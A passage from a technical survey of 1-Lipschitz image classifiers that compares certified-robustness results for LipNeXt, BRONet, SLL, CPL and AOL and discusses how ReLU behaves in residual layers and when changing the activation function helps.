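LipNeXt, a recent 1-Lipschitz classifier, has far better results than earlier networks. Several of its published comparisons help separate the causes of this improvement. In this table of CIFAR-10 results, the smallest LipNeXt is about the same size as BRONet, a 1-Lipschitz convolutional network that Lai and colleagues introduced in 2025.

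| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
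| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

At similar size and without generated images, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 0.6 points higher than BRONet's at 36/255 and 3.4 points higher at 108/255. This difference combines the effects of the activation, the optimiser and the way the network mixes pixels. It may also reflect the loss, since Lai and colleagues introduced BRONet with its own training loss, while Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt with an earlier one, EMMA. The contribution of the architecture alone is therefore unknown.

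Doubling LipNeXt's width quadruples its parameters. In networks trained without generated images, the doubling raised certified accuracy by 2.0 points at radius 36/255 but lowered it by 2.6 points at 108/255. Hu and colleagues found that still larger networks improved only in clean accuracy, which they attributed to overfitting on the small dataset.

Generated images had the largest effect. With the 256-million-parameter network unchanged, they added 6.0 points at 36/255 and 11.6 at 108/255. Doubling the number of parameters added another 2.5 points at 36/255. LipNeXt's best result at 36/255 therefore rose from 73.2% without generated data to 81.7% with it, and about 70% of that gain came from the data and 30% from the larger network.

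We cannot isolate the effect of the loss in the same way, because Hu and colleagues do not compare LipNeXt with different losses. But their ImageNet experiments show that accuracy depends strongly on the radius a network is trained for. They trained each network once for radius 36/255 and once for radius 1, setting the maximum radius in the loss to 1.5 times the test radius. The two-billion-parameter network reached 57.0% clean accuracy when trained for the smaller radius and 41.0% when trained for the larger one. Its certified accuracies at those radii were 41.2% and 22.4%.

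Simply lowering a network's permitted Lipschitz constant can raise certified accuracy by as much as a new activation usually does. Trockman and Kolter lowered the constant of their Cayley network from 1 to 0.85 without changing its architecture or activation. Certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 rose from 59.16% to 59.99%, while clean accuracy fell from 75.33% to 74.35%.

On ImageNet, the effects of scale and architecture are hard to separate. LipNeXt's 41.2% compares with 37.6% for BRONet without generated images and 40.7% with them, but BRONet has 86 million parameters, about 23 times fewer. Going from one to two billion parameters raised LipNeXt's result from 40.3% to 41.2%. On a subset of 400 classes, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised its certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

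### ReLU inside residual layers

Some competitive 1-Lipschitz networks use ReLU. One example is the SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL), which Araujo and colleagues introduced in 2023. Leaving out the bias, it computes

Φ(x) = x − 2A T⁻¹ ReLU(Aᵀx),

where T is a diagonal matrix. Its i-th diagonal entry is Σⱼ |AᵀA|ᵢⱼ qⱼ/qᵢ, and the positive numbers qᵢ are trainable. CPL, the residual design described earlier, has the same form but divides by the squared spectral norm of A instead of using T.

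If the columns of A are perpendicular, AᵀA is diagonal and T contains the squared lengths of the columns. Each active unit then acts as a reflection, as in the earlier one-unit residual layer, so the layer preserves the gradient's norm. If A is orthogonal, the layer reduces to −A|Aᵀx|, an absolute value between two rotations.

The separate scaling helps when the columns have different lengths. Suppose A has two perpendicular columns of lengths 1 and 0.5, and both units are active. CPL multiplies the first direction by −1 but the second by 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, so a gradient along the second loses half its length. In SLL the entries of T are 1 and 0.25, so SLL multiplies both directions by −1.

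Columns that are not perpendicular still cause losses. For two columns of length one, 60 degrees apart and with equal qᵢ, both entries of T are 1.5. If only one unit is active, the layer multiplies the component along that unit's column by 1 − 2/1.5 = −1/3. Hu and colleagues report that SLL layers become nearly orthogonal during training, which would make such losses small.

They list these results for networks trained on CIFAR-10 without generated images. AOL, unlike the other two, is not residual.

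| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | 236 million | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |

SLL and CPL have almost equal certified accuracy at 36/255, but SLL certifies 14.1 points more at 108/255 and its clean accuracy is 5.2 points lower. Training with a loss that encourages larger margins produces the same pattern, so the difference probably reflects training as well as the layer. SLL's results are close to AOL's at every radius, though the layers have different forms. On CIFAR-100, SLL certifies 36.7% at 36/255, about two points more than the 20-layer Householder network with all its additions, but with almost nine times as many parameters.

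Training with generated images narrows the differences. Hu and colleagues quote results from Lai and colleagues for seven kinds of layer, in networks of 59 to 83 million parameters. SLL, a residual layer with ReLU, reaches 76.8% certified accuracy at 36/255 on CIFAR-10, and the other six range from 76.4% to 78.3%. SLL is competitive, but this is not evidence that a network can do without gradient norm preservation, because ReLU in such a layer acts as a reflection.

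### When the choice matters

Changing the activation is most justified in a plain feed-forward network with orthogonal weights and ReLU. There, ReLU causes most of the avoidable loss of gradient, and MaxMin removes this loss without adding parameters. The estimated gain of about four points in certified accuracy at 36/255 is uncertain, but the Wasserstein results and the measured slopes support the same conclusion. In networks with spectral normalisation, it is better to change the weight constraint first.

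For a network that already uses MaxMin, switching to a learned angle or β-Abs adds perhaps half a point to one point of certified accuracy at radius 36/255. If a deep MaxMin network performs badly, a shallower one is worth trying before a different activation. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Singla and colleagues, the 20-layer MaxMin network's certified accuracy at this radius was 3.75 points higher than that of the 40-layer network with learned angles.
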